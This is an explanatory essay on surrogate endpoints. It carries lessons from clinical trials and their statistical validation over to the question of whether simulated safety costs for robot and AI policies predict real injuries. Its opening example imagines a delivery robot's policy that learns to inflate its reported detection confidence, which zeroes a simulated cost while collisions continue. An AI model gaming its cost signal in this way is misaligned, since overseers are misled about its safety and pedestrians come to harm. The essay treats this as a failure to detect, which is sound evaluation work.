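For a simulated counterpart, suppose a delivery robot's policy outputs a confidence that it has detected every pedestrian, and the simulator adds a cost of 1 whenever that confidence drops below 60%. Darkness causes both low confidence and collisions, so trips with a high cost also tend to have collisions. A policy trained against this cost can learn to output 70% where it used to output 50% without driving any differently, so the cost falls to zero while the robot hits just as many people as before.

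In other cases, several causal paths lead to the harm, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. Heart attacks depend on cholesterol, but also on blood pressure and clotting, so a drug that improves only cholesterol can prevent only some of them. Similarly, suppose a fleet of robots injures 20 people a year, 10 by hitting them and 10 by making drivers and cyclists brake suddenly. The simulated cost counts only contacts with people. A new policy halves the contacts, both in the simulator and on the street, but causes just as much sudden braking. The simulated cost falls by 50%, but injuries fall by only 25%, from 20 to 15.

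A surrogate can also miss a real benefit when the treatment works by a route that the surrogate does not reflect. In DeMets's example from diabetes, tight control of blood sugar increased microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), but patients did better in the long term. Similarly, if a robot moves at half speed near people but as many of them still bump into it, a simulated cost that adds 1 per contact stays the same, although each impact carries a quarter of the energy. An engineer who relied on that cost would reject a change that prevents injuries.

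The most dangerous case is a treatment with effects unrelated to the disease. Torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure and aldosterone was probably of this kind, though it may not have caused the deaths. Suppose a robot's new policy avoids pedestrians by steering into the cycle lane, and the simulator has no cyclists. Contacts with pedestrians really do fall, and the simulated safety cost measures this correctly. But cyclists crash while swerving around the robot, and if these crashes cause more injuries than the policy prevents among pedestrians, total injuries rise.

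These categories are easier to apply afterwards than in advance. Nobody could have used the diagram to predict the result of the torcetrapib trial, and researchers still do not know which mechanism caused the deaths. An engineer has one advantage over a doctor here, because a simulator can record everything a policy does. Comparing the old and new policies on behaviour that the cost does not measure, such as where they drive and how often they stop, would reveal the move into the cycle lane even if the simulator contained no cyclists.

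### Surrogates that earned trust

Other surrogates have worked well for decades. One is HIV viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in a patient's blood. The virus causes the disease, and antiretroviral drugs stop it from multiplying, so viral load measures what the treatment attacks. Trials in the 1990s showed that drug combinations which suppressed the virus more strongly also prevented more cases of AIDS and more deaths.

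The count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, was a less reliable surrogate than viral load. A higher count looks like a recovery, but DeMets lists a case in which treatment raised the count without any effect on AIDS. Viral load is trusted for drugs that act on the virus, though it would be a poor guide to a treatment that helps the immune system cope with the virus already present.

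Evidence from a wider range of treatments supports blood pressure as a surrogate. Diuretics lower it by making the kidneys remove salt and water, while other drugs relax blood vessels. Several of these classes have reduced strokes in large trials. Their side effects differ, so their shared effect on blood pressure is the most likely reason for the benefit. It is therefore reasonable to expect a new class of drug that lowers blood pressure to reduce strokes, although it could still do harm in some other way.

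LDL cholesterol is the clearest example of a surrogate whose trustworthiness can depend on the type of drug. Bujkiewicz and colleagues use it to illustrate the three kinds of evidence a surrogate needs: a biological mechanism that connects it to the outcome, an association in individual patients (people with worse levels tend to have worse outcomes), and evidence from randomised trials that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. The third is the most useful for predicting what a new treatment will do. For statins, the most common cholesterol drugs, LDL cholesterol has all three.

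But statins also reduce inflammation and stabilize the deposits in arteries. Some of their benefit may come from these effects rather than from lower LDL, so a drug that lowers LDL by the same amount without them could save fewer lives. DeMets lists an older trial, the Coronary Drug Project, in which treatment lowered cholesterol with no evidence that patients lived longer. Torcetrapib is a stronger warning because it lowered LDL by a quarter, and anyone who had applied the statins' record to that figure would have wrongly predicted fewer heart attacks and deaths. DeMets advises against assuming that success carries over from one class of drug to another, or even between drugs in the same class.

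For a simulated cost, the nearest equivalent of a drug class is a set of policy changes that work in the same way. Suppose ten changes each made a robot slow down earlier near people, and all ten reduced both the simulated cost and real injuries. An eleventh change of that kind would probably reduce both too. The same ten results would be much weaker evidence that a policy would reduce injuries if it lowered the cost by having the robot take a different route.

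## Testing a surrogate within a single trial

The drug trials exposed bad surrogates only after patients had come to harm. Statisticians have looked for a way to judge a surrogate from a single trial that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Most of this work starts from the strict standard in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989). Under this standard, a surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a sound way to test whether the treatment affects the outcome.

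### Prentice's criteria

Write $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $Y$ for the outcome. For a robot, $Z$ is the choice between the old policy and the new one. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, break Prentice's standard into four criteria:

- The treatment changes the outcome: $P(Y\mid Z)\neq P(Y)$.
- The treatment changes the surrogate: $P(S\mid Z)\neq P(S)$.
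- The surrogate predicts the outcome: $P(Y\mid S)\neq P(Y)$.
- To someone who knows the surrogate, the treatment tells nothing more about the outcome: $P(Y\mid S,Z)=P(Y\mid S)$.

Suppose 10% of runs under an old policy break a safety rule. Someone is injured in 10% of runs with a violation and 1% of runs without one, so injuries occur in 1.9% of all runs. A new policy breaks the rule in only 5% of runs, and the two injury rates stay the same. Injuries then fall to 1.45% of runs, and the violation count meets all four criteria. If you know whether a run had a violation, learning which policy was used does not change your estimate of the injury risk.

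The last criterion is the most important, and it is rarely met because any treatment effect that bypasses the surrogate violates it. For example, if a cancer drug shrinks tumours but poisons some patients, tumour size fails the criterion, because two patients with equally shrunken tumours face different risks depending on whether they took the drug.

Prentice also shows how hard it is to define a yes-or-no surrogate that passes. For example, a screening trial might use "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death. The definition has to be broad enough that women without an advanced cancer have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that screening doesn't change the risk for women who have one. A designer who counts contacts above a certain force has the same problem. If the threshold is high, some uncounted contacts still hurt people, and a new policy may cause more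 of them. If it is low, the count includes both nudges and contacts that break a leg, and a new policy may change the proportion of each.

A surrogate that passes the test passes only for the treatments compared in the trial. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of using surrogates, and pointed to a large prevention trial that lowered blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

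Confirming the main criterion is also difficult, because researchers must prove that a difference is zero. Buyse and Molenberghs use a trial of the drug interferon-α in 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. The surrogate was losing two lines on a reading chart by six months, and the outcome was losing three lines by one year. The drug was harmful, multiplying the odds of the one-year loss by 1.93. Among patients with the same six-month result, the factor was 1.44, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). The surrogate therefore passes, but passing is easier in a smaller trial, and one this small would also have missed a sizeable effect that bypassed the surrogate.

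### The proportion explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed measuring how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. Let $\beta$ be the effect of treatment on the outcome, and $\beta_S$ the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. The proportion explained is

$$PE = 1-\frac{\beta_S}{\beta}.$$

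The proportion of the treatment effect explained by the surrogate equals 1 if the surrogate accounts for the whole effect and 0 if adjusting for the surrogate leaves the effect unchanged. Freedman and colleagues would accept a surrogate if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this proportion were above, say, 0.5 or 0.75.

In the eye trial, Buyse and Molenberghs also analysed the number of letters patients could read. The two groups differed by 2.83 letters at six months and 4.12 at one year. Each extra letter at six months went with about 0.95 extra letters at one year, so the early difference accounts for 0.95 × 2.83 = 2.7 of the 4.12 letters. This leaves $\beta_S$ at about 1.4, and the proportion explained is 0.65. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 1.51, so the surrogate might explain none of the effect or all of it.

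The problem is that the denominator, a one-year difference of 4.12 letters, has a standard error of 2.32, so the effect is only 1.8 times its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculated that even if a surrogate explains the whole treatment effect, a trial whose effect is twice its standard error has at best a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of it. When the effect is four times its standard error, that chance rises to as much as 92%, but the chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least three-quarters is still only about 25%.

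For the hypothetical sidewalk fleet in which one policy halves injuries, the company would need about 150 injuries, or 55 years of driving, to get an effect of four standard errors. By then it would know from the injuries themselves which policy was safer. The result could still help with later policies of the same kind, but not with the choice that prompted the trial.

Large medical trials have not done much better. Freedman and colleagues analysed a cholesterol drug tested in 3,806 men for an average of 7.4 years, and Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, lists estimates for several cancers:

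| Condition | Surrogate | Outcome | Proportion explained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | Vision at six months | Vision at one year | 0.65 | −0.22 to 1.51 |
| High cholesterol | Cholesterol at one year | Heart attack or death from heart disease | 0.50 | 0.07 to 5.91 |
| Ovarian cancer | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 1.34 | 0.73 to 1.95 |
| Colorectal cancer | Progression-free survival | Overall survival | 0.51 | −4.97 to 5.99 |

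As the ovarian figure shows, the proportion explained can fall outside the range of 0 to 1, so it isn't a true proportion. It exceeds 1 when adjusting for the surrogate reverses the direction of the treatment effect, and falls below 0 when adjusting makes the effect larger.

It also mixes two questions. In the eye trial, 0.65 is 0.95 × 2.83/4.12, where 0.95 reflects how closely a patient's early and late vision agree and 2.83/4.12 compares the drug's effects on the two. Buyse and Molenberghs recommend reporting these separately. The correlation between early and late vision within each treatment group was 0.75, with a narrow interval of 0.69 to 0.82. The relative effect (the effect on the outcome divided by the effect on the surrogate) was 1.45, with an interval from −0.48 to 3.39 that they call "hopelessly wide". One trial can therefore show quite precisely how well the surrogate predicts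 what happens to individual patients, but very little about whether a treatment that improves the surrogate will improve the outcome.

### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can predict the outcome well under both treatments and still point the wrong way, which is the surrogate paradox that the heart-rhythm drugs produced. Change the earlier example so that the new policy also drives faster:

| | Runs with a violation | Injury rate with a violation | Injury rate without one | Injury rate over all runs |
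|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.9% |
| New policy | 5% | 20% | 2% | 2.9% |

Under the new policy, violations fall by half but injuries rise by half. Runs with a violation still account for one injury per hundred runs overall, so the whole increase comes from clean runs, which engineers are unlikely to investigate. Checking whether violations predict injuries would not reveal the problem, because under either policy a run with a violation is ten times as likely to hurt somebody as a clean one.

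The proportion explained would reveal the problem here. On the logarithm of the injury rate, it is 1 − ln 2/ln(2.9/1.9) = −0.64. It is negative because the drop in violations reduces injuries while the higher speed increases them. But calculating it requires injury counts for the new policy, and those counts already show that injuries rose.

### Three conditions that exclude the paradox

Statisticians have worked out what has to be true for a better surrogate to guarantee an outcome that is at least no worse. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, cite three sufficient conditions that Wang and Taylor published in 2002, and Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, give a closely related set. Let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the costs of a run under the old and new policies, and let $\mu_0(c)$ and $\mu_1(c)$ be the average harm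 in runs that cost $c$. For costs, where lower is better, the conditions become:

- Costlier runs do at least as much harm: $\mu_0(c)$ never falls as $c$ rises.
- The new policy shifts the whole distribution of costs downwards: $P(C_1>c)\le P(C_0>c)$ for every $c$.
- At equal cost, the new policy does no more harm: $\mu_1(c)\le\mu_0(c)$ for every $c$.

Together they give

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_1(C_1)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\mu_0(C_1)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[\mu_0(C_0)].$$

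The right-hand term is the old policy's harm, 1.9% in the example. The middle term combines the new policy's violations with the old policy's injury rates, which gives 1.45%. The left-hand term is the new policy's actual harm, which should be no higher than 1.45% but is 2.9%. The example breaks the condition on harm at equal cost because the new policy doubles the injury rate, both in runs with a violation and in runs without one. The other two conditions hold.

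The condition on the distribution of costs matters for safe reinforcement learning because a constrained Markov decision process limits only the average cost. Suppose every run under an old policy has a cost of 2, while under a new policy 90% of runs have a cost of 0 and 10% have a cost of 15. The average cost falls from 2 to 1.5. But if 0.1% of runs with a cost of 2 injure somebody, 5% of runs with a cost of 15 do, and runs with a cost of 0 never do, then the share of runs that injure somebody rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

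A failed condition is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the surrogate is misleading, because a policy can break a condition without causing the paradox. If the faster policy raised injury rates at equal cost by 20% instead of doubling them, injuries would still fall, from 1.9% to 1.74%. In this example, the paradox begins only when the increase passes 31%.

The paradox can even occur when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, repeat an invented example about heart-rhythm drugs, with two kinds of patient whom doctors cannot tell apart:

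| | Sturdy patients | Fragile patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 70% | 30% |
| Regular rhythm without the drug | 2% | 98% |
| Regular rhythm with the drug | 99% | 79% |
| Survival with a regular rhythm | 99% | 98% |
| Survival with an irregular rhythm | 98% | 0% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a regular rhythm from 31% to 93%, but survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%. Most of the patients whose rhythm it corrects had little need of the correction, and it disturbs the rhythm of some who cannot survive without a regular one. A driving policy could similarly lower its simulated cost while causing more harm if that cost counts a scraped bin and an injured cyclist equally.

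Yin and colleagues derive a test for cases like this. It needs injury data only for the old treatment, along with an estimate of the surrogate's average effect on the outcome. The test is of little use when harm is rare. With the old policy's figures from the robot example and a new policy that violates in 5% of runs, it could rule out the paradox only if a violation raised the chance of injury by more than 94 percentage points.

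### Principal stratification

Comparing runs with the same surrogate value can be unfair to a treatment, because the treatment affects which runs end up with that value. Suppose the old and new policies both break the rule in the hardest 5% of situations, where each injures someone in 16% of runs. In another 5%, only the old policy breaks the rule, and it injures someone in 4% of runs, compared with 1% for the new policy. In the remaining 90%, neither policy breaks the rule, and each injures someone in 1% of runs.

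The injury rate in runs with a violation is then 10% under the old policy and 16% under the new one. The rate is higher only because the new policy has eliminated the mild violations. The new policy is no more dangerous in any situation, and the overall injury rate falls from 1.9% to 1.75%. The surrogate still fails Prentice's main criterion, because the new policy appears to do more harm at equal cost.

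Principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002, avoids this by grouping patients according to what their surrogate would be under each treatment. A principal surrogate must satisfy

$$P(Y_0\mid S_0=S_1=s)=P(Y_1\mid S_0=S_1=s)\quad\text{for every } s,$$

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark results under the old and new treatment. In words, if the treatment would not change a group's surrogate, it should not change how often that group suffers the outcome. The example passes, with injury rates of 16% and 16% where both policies break the rule, and 1% and 1% where neither does.

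In medicine, a patient gets only one of the treatments, so researchers cannot observe both $S_0$ and $S_1$ and have to rely on assumptions about the missing value. Passing a surrogate test also does not rule out every kind of harm. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which a treatment does not worsen anyone's surrogate, meets Prentice's main criterion and improves outcomes on average, but still harms 23.5% of individuals. They give a similar case for principal surrogates.

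### Carrying a surrogate to a new trial

Researchers can easily check whether the paradox occurred in a finished trial, because they measured the outcome. But they need to know whether it will occur in the next trial, where they measure only the surrogate. Hsiao and colleagues point out that researchers can test the three conditions only in the finished trial. Even if the conditions hold there, they rule out the paradox in the next trial only if the relation between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same, which is unlikely.

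Hsiao and colleagues therefore ask how much that relation would have to change for the treatment to do harm. They generate many altered versions of the relation found in the finished trial and apply each to the surrogate values from the new trial. The resilience probability is the share of versions in which the treatment does harm, so a low value is good, despite the name.

In a simplified version of the robot example, suppose an earlier study found injury rates of 10% with a violation and 1% without one, under both policies it compared. The latest policy cuts the violation rate from 10% to 5%. Injuries rise overall only if the injury rates with and without a violation are more than 31% higher under the latest policy than in the earlier study. If such rates typically vary by about 10% from one policy to another (a standard deviation of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale), the probability that injuries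 rise is about 0.3%. If they vary by about 30%, it is 18%.

The answer depends almost entirely on how much variation the researcher allows, and a single earlier study does not show how much to allow. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) estimates this from several completed trials. A company that has released several policies and counted injuries under each could do the same if the next policy differs from the earlier ones no more than they differ from each other. A policy trained heavily to reduce the simulated cost may well differ more.

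A policy can also reduce injuries in one population and increase them in another, even if it behaves the same way in both. Suppose a policy lowers the injury rate from 1% to 0.5% on quiet streets and raises it from 3% to 4% on busy ones. In a city where 90% of trips use quiet streets, the overall rate falls from 1.2% to 0.85%. In a city where only half of trips use quiet streets, it rises from 2% to 2.25%.

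*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for such differences by reweighting the original trial to match the new population. No trial can reveal how each patient's results with the treatment relate to the same patient's results without it, so the method takes the worst case over the possible relationships. If the data cannot rule out that the surrogate misleads, the paper's measure of the surrogate's value shrinks towards zero. The reweighting assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics respond alike in both populations. For the robot, this means that a busy street in the new city has to be as dangerous as a busy street in the old one.

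### No shared unit

All of these tests, except simple comparisons of average effects, require measuring the surrogate and the outcome on the same unit. In medicine the unit is a patient, who has a cholesterol level and may have a heart attack. A simulated run and a real run are different events, so a simulated violation can't be paired with an injury from the same run.

Totals cannot make up for this. If 10% of simulated runs have a violation and 1.9% of real runs cause an injury, there is no fact about how many of the injuries happened in runs with violations. Depending on the arbitrary order in which the runs are matched, the injury rate among runs with violations could range from 0%, if none of the injuries fall in those runs, to 19%, if all of them do. Prentice's third criterion, that the surrogate predicts the outcome, and the main criterion are both meaningless until someone specifies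 which simulated run belongs with which real one.

A company can avoid the problem by using real violations as the surrogate, since a real trip can have both a violation and an injury. That tests whether violations lead to harm, but it doesn't test the simulator. The company can also match simulated runs to real ones by their conditions, as Sohail and colleagues did when they tried the same noise patches on a simulated rover and a real one. Matching works for a short track in a laboratory, but two trips on a street that share a route and a time of day may have almost nothing else in common.

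### Replaying recorded situations

Replay, which Waymo used for fatal crashes and OpenAI for chat conversations, gives simulated and real runs a better common unit, the recorded moment. A company rebuilds a moment from a real trip in the simulator and lets a policy take over from there. That moment has a real result under the policy that was originally driving and a simulated cost under any policy the company tries.

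If the old policy drove all the recorded trips, engineers can test whether its simulated cost at a given moment predicts a real injury shortly afterwards. They still can't test Prentice's main criterion, because they have no real results for the new policy.

The company could fill that gap by assigning real trips to the two policies at random. It could then replay each trip in simulation under both policies, so that every trip has two simulated costs and one real result. Among trips where the two simulated costs are the same, it could compare real injuries between the trips driven under each policy. This is close to the comparison that principal stratification requires and that doctors cannot make directly. It would distinguish a policy that has eliminated its mild violations from one that is twice as dangerous in every situation.

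The choice of moments to replay can easily bias the comparison. Suppose a type of encounter ends in injury 1% of the time, depending on details too fine for the recording to capture. If a company replays 100 encounters that ended in injury, it should expect about one injury in simulation, so injuries would appear to fall by 99% even if the policy were the same. The replays should therefore start at moments chosen without regard to what happened next, and early enough that the policies have not yet influenced the situation.

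The rebuilt scene has to respond realistically too. A recorded pedestrian who stepped back from the robot under the old policy will step back at the same instant in the replay, even if the robot has already stopped three metres away under the new policy. Simulated pedestrians who react to the robot avoid that problem, but the result depends on whether their reactions are realistic. Engineers can partly check this by replaying each trip with the policy that drove it and measuring how often the simulator reproduces what happened. This check does not cover reactions to things that only the new policy does.

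Even with perfect replays, the company would have to wait for enough real injuries to compare. In the meantime, it could use real violations as the outcome. That would test how well the simulator predicts violations, but not how well violations predict harm.

Comparisons of average effects need no shared unit. A company can separately measure how much a change of policy lowers the simulated cost and how much it lowers real injuries, then divide the second by the first to get Buyse and Molenberghs's relative effect. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a related measure based on ranks. For one random run under each policy, let $U_S$ be the probability that the new policy's run has the better surrogate, counting a tie as half, and let $U_Y$ be the same probability for the outcome. The surrogate is good if the difference $\delta=U_Y-U_S$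 is close to zero.

When injuries are rare, a bad surrogate can pass this test far too easily. In the example where violations halve and injuries rise by half, nearly all pairs of runs tie, so $U_S$ is 0.525, $U_Y$ is 0.495 and $\delta$ is only −0.03. Hughes and colleagues use a margin of 0.1 in their simulations, and with that margin the violation count would pass as a valid surrogate. The margin would have to be much narrower for injuries this rare.

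The relative effect shows the reversal immediately because it is negative. But Molenberghs points out that estimating it from a single trial amounts to fitting a line through the origin and one point. Such a line fits any result perfectly, so testing whether the ratio stays the same requires further policy changes.

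## Testing a surrogate across many trials

In 2000 Buyse, Molenberghs and three other biostatisticians proposed combining many trials. Each trial contributes a pair of effects, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. If the pairs lie close to a line, researchers can use a new treatment's effect on the surrogate to predict its effect on the outcome.

For a robot company, each policy change is a trial. The company compares the old and new policies in the simulator and on the street, and records the reductions in simulated cost and real harm.

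### Trial-level R²

Let $s_i$ be the true effect of change $i$ on the surrogate and $y_i$ its true effect on the outcome, with positive numbers meaning an improvement in both. The usual measure of trial-level surrogacy is their squared correlation across changes:

$$R^2=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,y)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(s)\,\operatorname{Var}(y)}.$$

Trial-level R² is the share of the variation in $y$ that a straight-line prediction from $s$ accounts for. It ranges from 0, where a straight line does not help predict the effect on the outcome, to 1, where the effect on the surrogate determines the effect on the outcome.

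A surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes well and still have a trial-level R² near zero. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Some patients take drugs to shrink the tumour before surgery, and they have a pathological complete response if the removed tissue contains no cancer. Patients with a complete response later relapsed or died at 0.44 times the rate of the others. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the trial-level R² was 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so a drug's effect on the share of complete responses barely predicted its effect on relapses and deaths. Targeted Oncology's *Rethinking Rectal Cancer End Points* reports the same lack of a trial-level link in 25 trials of rectal cancer.

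Buyse and colleagues offer one explanation that could apply to robots too. After surgery, doctors may give stronger treatment to patients whose tumours did not disappear. If that treatment works, a drug that produces fewer complete responses can lead to the same survival as one that produces more. A robot company does something similar if it assigns extra remote supervisors to policies that score badly in simulation. The supervisors prevent some of the injuries that the simulator predicted, so the simulated cost appears to predict injuries less well than it would if every policy had the same supervision.

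Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, has been a much better surrogate. In eight trials of treatment after surgery for early HER2-positive breast cancer, its trial-level R² with overall survival was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00), after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. Some of this agreement arises because both measures count deaths, an overlap that a simulated cost does not have with real injuries.

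*A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) reviews 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for overall survival in colorectal cancer. The median R² values for the three main ones were:

| Surrogate | Patients | Median trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival | Stage II or III colon cancer | 0.92 |
| Progression-free survival | Metastatic cancer | 0.55 |
| Share of patients whose tumours shrink | Metastatic cancer | 0.33 |

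Only disease-free survival consistently had high-quality evidence behind it.

### Cut-offs and the surrogate threshold effect

In *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011), Germany's assessment agency, IQWiG, proposed cut-offs for the correlation $R$. A surrogate is valid if a reliable validation study finds a correlation of at least 0.85 (an R² of 0.72), and not valid if the correlation is 0.7 or below (an R² of 0.49). For a surrogate to count as valid, the agency also wants the lower confidence limit to reach 0.85. Disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer narrowly misses the 0.85 cut-off, because its R² of 0.67 corresponds to a correlation of 0.82.

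Between the two cut-offs, IQWiG uses the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict a benefit on the outcome with a stated level of confidence. IQWiG accepts proof of a benefit only if the whole 95% confidence interval for a new drug's effect on the surrogate lies beyond the threshold. If only the 80% interval does, it accepts at most an "indication". A weaker surrogate has a higher threshold, but a large enough effect can still exceed it.

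Few surrogates pass. According to *Review of Surrogate Endpoints' Acceptance Trends in German HTA*, 151 German assessments between 2011 and June 2025 involved surrogates, but the authorities accepted only six different ones. In *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, Buch and Schönstein (2025), who work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, simulated a surrogate with a true correlation of 0.85 and treatments that cut the rates of progression and death by 30%. Five trials with 1,000 patients each had only about a 40% chance of validating it by the threshold method. They suggest looser standards, though these would not make five trials any more informative.

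### Why individual-level tests cannot settle it

When software companies change a product built on a language model, they can score the new version on a set of test tasks, which is quick, or run an A/B test, which randomly gives users the old or new version and measures what they do. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a company can safely skip the A/B test. A robot company that wants to skip a street trial needs to answer the same question.

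Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proves that individual-level and trial-level surrogacy are independent by constructing a case of each without the other. In the first case, the outcome of each run is a multiple of its surrogate plus random noise. The treatment therefore affects the outcome only through the surrogate, and all of Prentice's criteria hold within every trial. The multiple differs between trials, which are equally likely to be of four kinds:

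| Effect on surrogate | Change in outcome per unit of surrogate | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Whether the surrogate improves by 1 or 2, the outcome is equally likely to improve or get worse, so the trial-level R² is zero.

In the second case, each treatment shifts the average surrogate and the average outcome by the same amount, but each run's surrogate and outcome vary around those averages independently of each other. The effect on the surrogate then predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly. But Prentice's main criterion fails, because knowing which treatment a run had still helps predict its outcome once its surrogate is known.

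The first case is artificial because the surrogate's link with the outcome reverses from one trial to another. The second is close to what we hope for in a simulator. A simulated trip and a real trip have separate random events, but a policy change could still have the same average effect on both.

### Correcting for noise

A company sees only estimates of $s_i$ and $y_i$, because every test has a limited number of runs. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, they increase both variances but leave the covariance unchanged on average. The squared correlation between the estimates therefore tends towards

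$$\kappa_s\,\kappa_y\,R^2,\qquad \kappa_s=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)+\sigma_s^2},$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the average noise variance in the surrogate's estimated effects, and $\kappa_y$ is the same ratio for the outcome. These ratios are called reliabilities. In Schultzberg's running example, a company makes changes to a customer-support agent. The effects on test scores have a true variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, so their reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. The effects on customers have a true variance of 0.09 and an equal noise variance, so their reliability is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the company might wrongly give up on a useful test.

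The remedy is to subtract the noise variances before calculating R². Bujkiewicz and colleagues call a plain regression unsuitable for evaluating surrogates because it ignores this noise. Schultzberg tested the correction in simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as signal. The uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53, though a typical corrected estimate was still off by about 0.17.

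Subtracting noise does not help if the scoring errors differ between the old and new versions. Suppose an old robot policy touches something in 10% of simulated runs and the collision detector catches 90% of those contacts, giving a measured rate of 9%. The new policy touches something in 12% of runs, but it tends to glide along obstacles and the detector catches only 60% of those contacts, giving a measured rate of 7.2%. Contacts have risen by a fifth, yet the simulated cost has fallen by a fifth. Running more simulations would reduce the random error but not this bias.

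### How large an improvement has to be

The correlation alone does not tell a company which changes to release. In the customer-support example, the average change improves the test score by 0.5 percentage points and the share of customers whose problems get solved by 0.05 points. If the true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, an observed improvement of $x$ points in the test score predicts an improvement for customers of

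$$m(x)=0.05+\frac{0.465}{5}\,(x-0.5),$$

where 0.465 is the covariance of the true effects and 5 is the variance of the observed test-score effects, noise included. The actual effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. The chance that a change brings customers no benefit, or makes things worse, is then:

| Observed improvement in test score | Predicted improvement for customers | Chance of no benefit or harm |
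|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.10 points | 33% |
| 2 points | 0.19 points | 19% |
| 2.94 points | 0.28 points | 10% |
| 5.38 points | 0.50 points | 1% |

If the company accepts a 10% risk, its surrogate threshold effect is 2.94 points. Without running an A/B test, it can release the 14% of changes that score above 2.94 and drop the 6% that score below −3.02, which have at most a 10% chance of helping. It still has to A/B test the other 80%.

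A 10% risk may be acceptable for a support agent but not for a robot among pedestrians. At a 1% risk, the threshold rises to 5.38 points, and only about one change in 70 would reach it. The calculation also doesn't include the size of a mistake, so a change that causes one extra injury a year counts the same as one that causes ten.

Schultzberg applied the method to real experiments by Upworthy, a website that showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. Across 183 changes of headline, the reliabilities were 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for clicks, so noise was a minor problem. Even so, the corrected R² was only 0.023. The threshold at a 10% risk was 134 points, but the largest possible improvement was 100, so under the method, every change needed an A/B test.

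That was the right decision, but in a fairly easy case. The model rated clarity while the outcome was clicks, and a headline can attract clicks by being vague. The experiment shows that the method can reject a poor surrogate, but the method released no changes, so the results don't show how often it is right to release one.

### Could noise explain ManiGuard's result?

In ManiGuard's tests, simulated and real violation rates had a correlation of 0.09 across twelve combinations of policy, task and scene, with 30 runs on each side. Schultzberg's correction can show whether the small number of runs hid a stronger relationship. If $k$ of 30 runs have a violation, chance contributes a variance of about $k(30-k)/29$ to that count. Averages over the twelve combinations give these figures for the counts that Peng and colleagues published:

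| | Observed variance | Variance from chance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated violations | 19.8 | 2.8 | 0.86 |
| Real violations | 67.8 | 4.8 | 0.93 |

Dividing 0.09 by $\sqrt{0.86\times0.93}$, or 0.89, gives a corrected correlation of 0.10. With 30 runs per combination, a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.89, so noise from the limited number of runs cannot explain a correlation as low as 0.09.

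However, the reliability of 0.86 is high mostly because the simulator recorded violations only in the drawer task. Within that task, the reliability of the simulated counts is only 0.31, so a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.54. The observed correlation is 0.02, but with only six points, chance could easily produce a gap that large.

With only twelve points, the margin of error is still wide after correcting for noise, so the simulator could be either useless or moderately informative for predicting violations.

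They also compare violation rates, whereas trial-level surrogacy is about changes in those rates. Replacing GR00T with π0.5 in the drawer task had these effects, out of 30 runs each:

| Scene | Simulated violations | Real violations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 → 6 | 21 → 4 |
| Altered | 9 → 4 | 4 → 19 |

The simulated improvement was about the same in both scenes, but real violations fell sharply in the original scene and rose sharply in the altered one. Each real difference is about five times its standard error, so neither is likely to be due to chance. Each simulated difference is less than twice its standard error, so more simulated runs might have shown a larger gap between the scenes. A company that had tested this change only in the original scene would have had good reason to trust the simulator, and would have been badly wrong about the altered scene.

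### Whether the next change resembles the past ones

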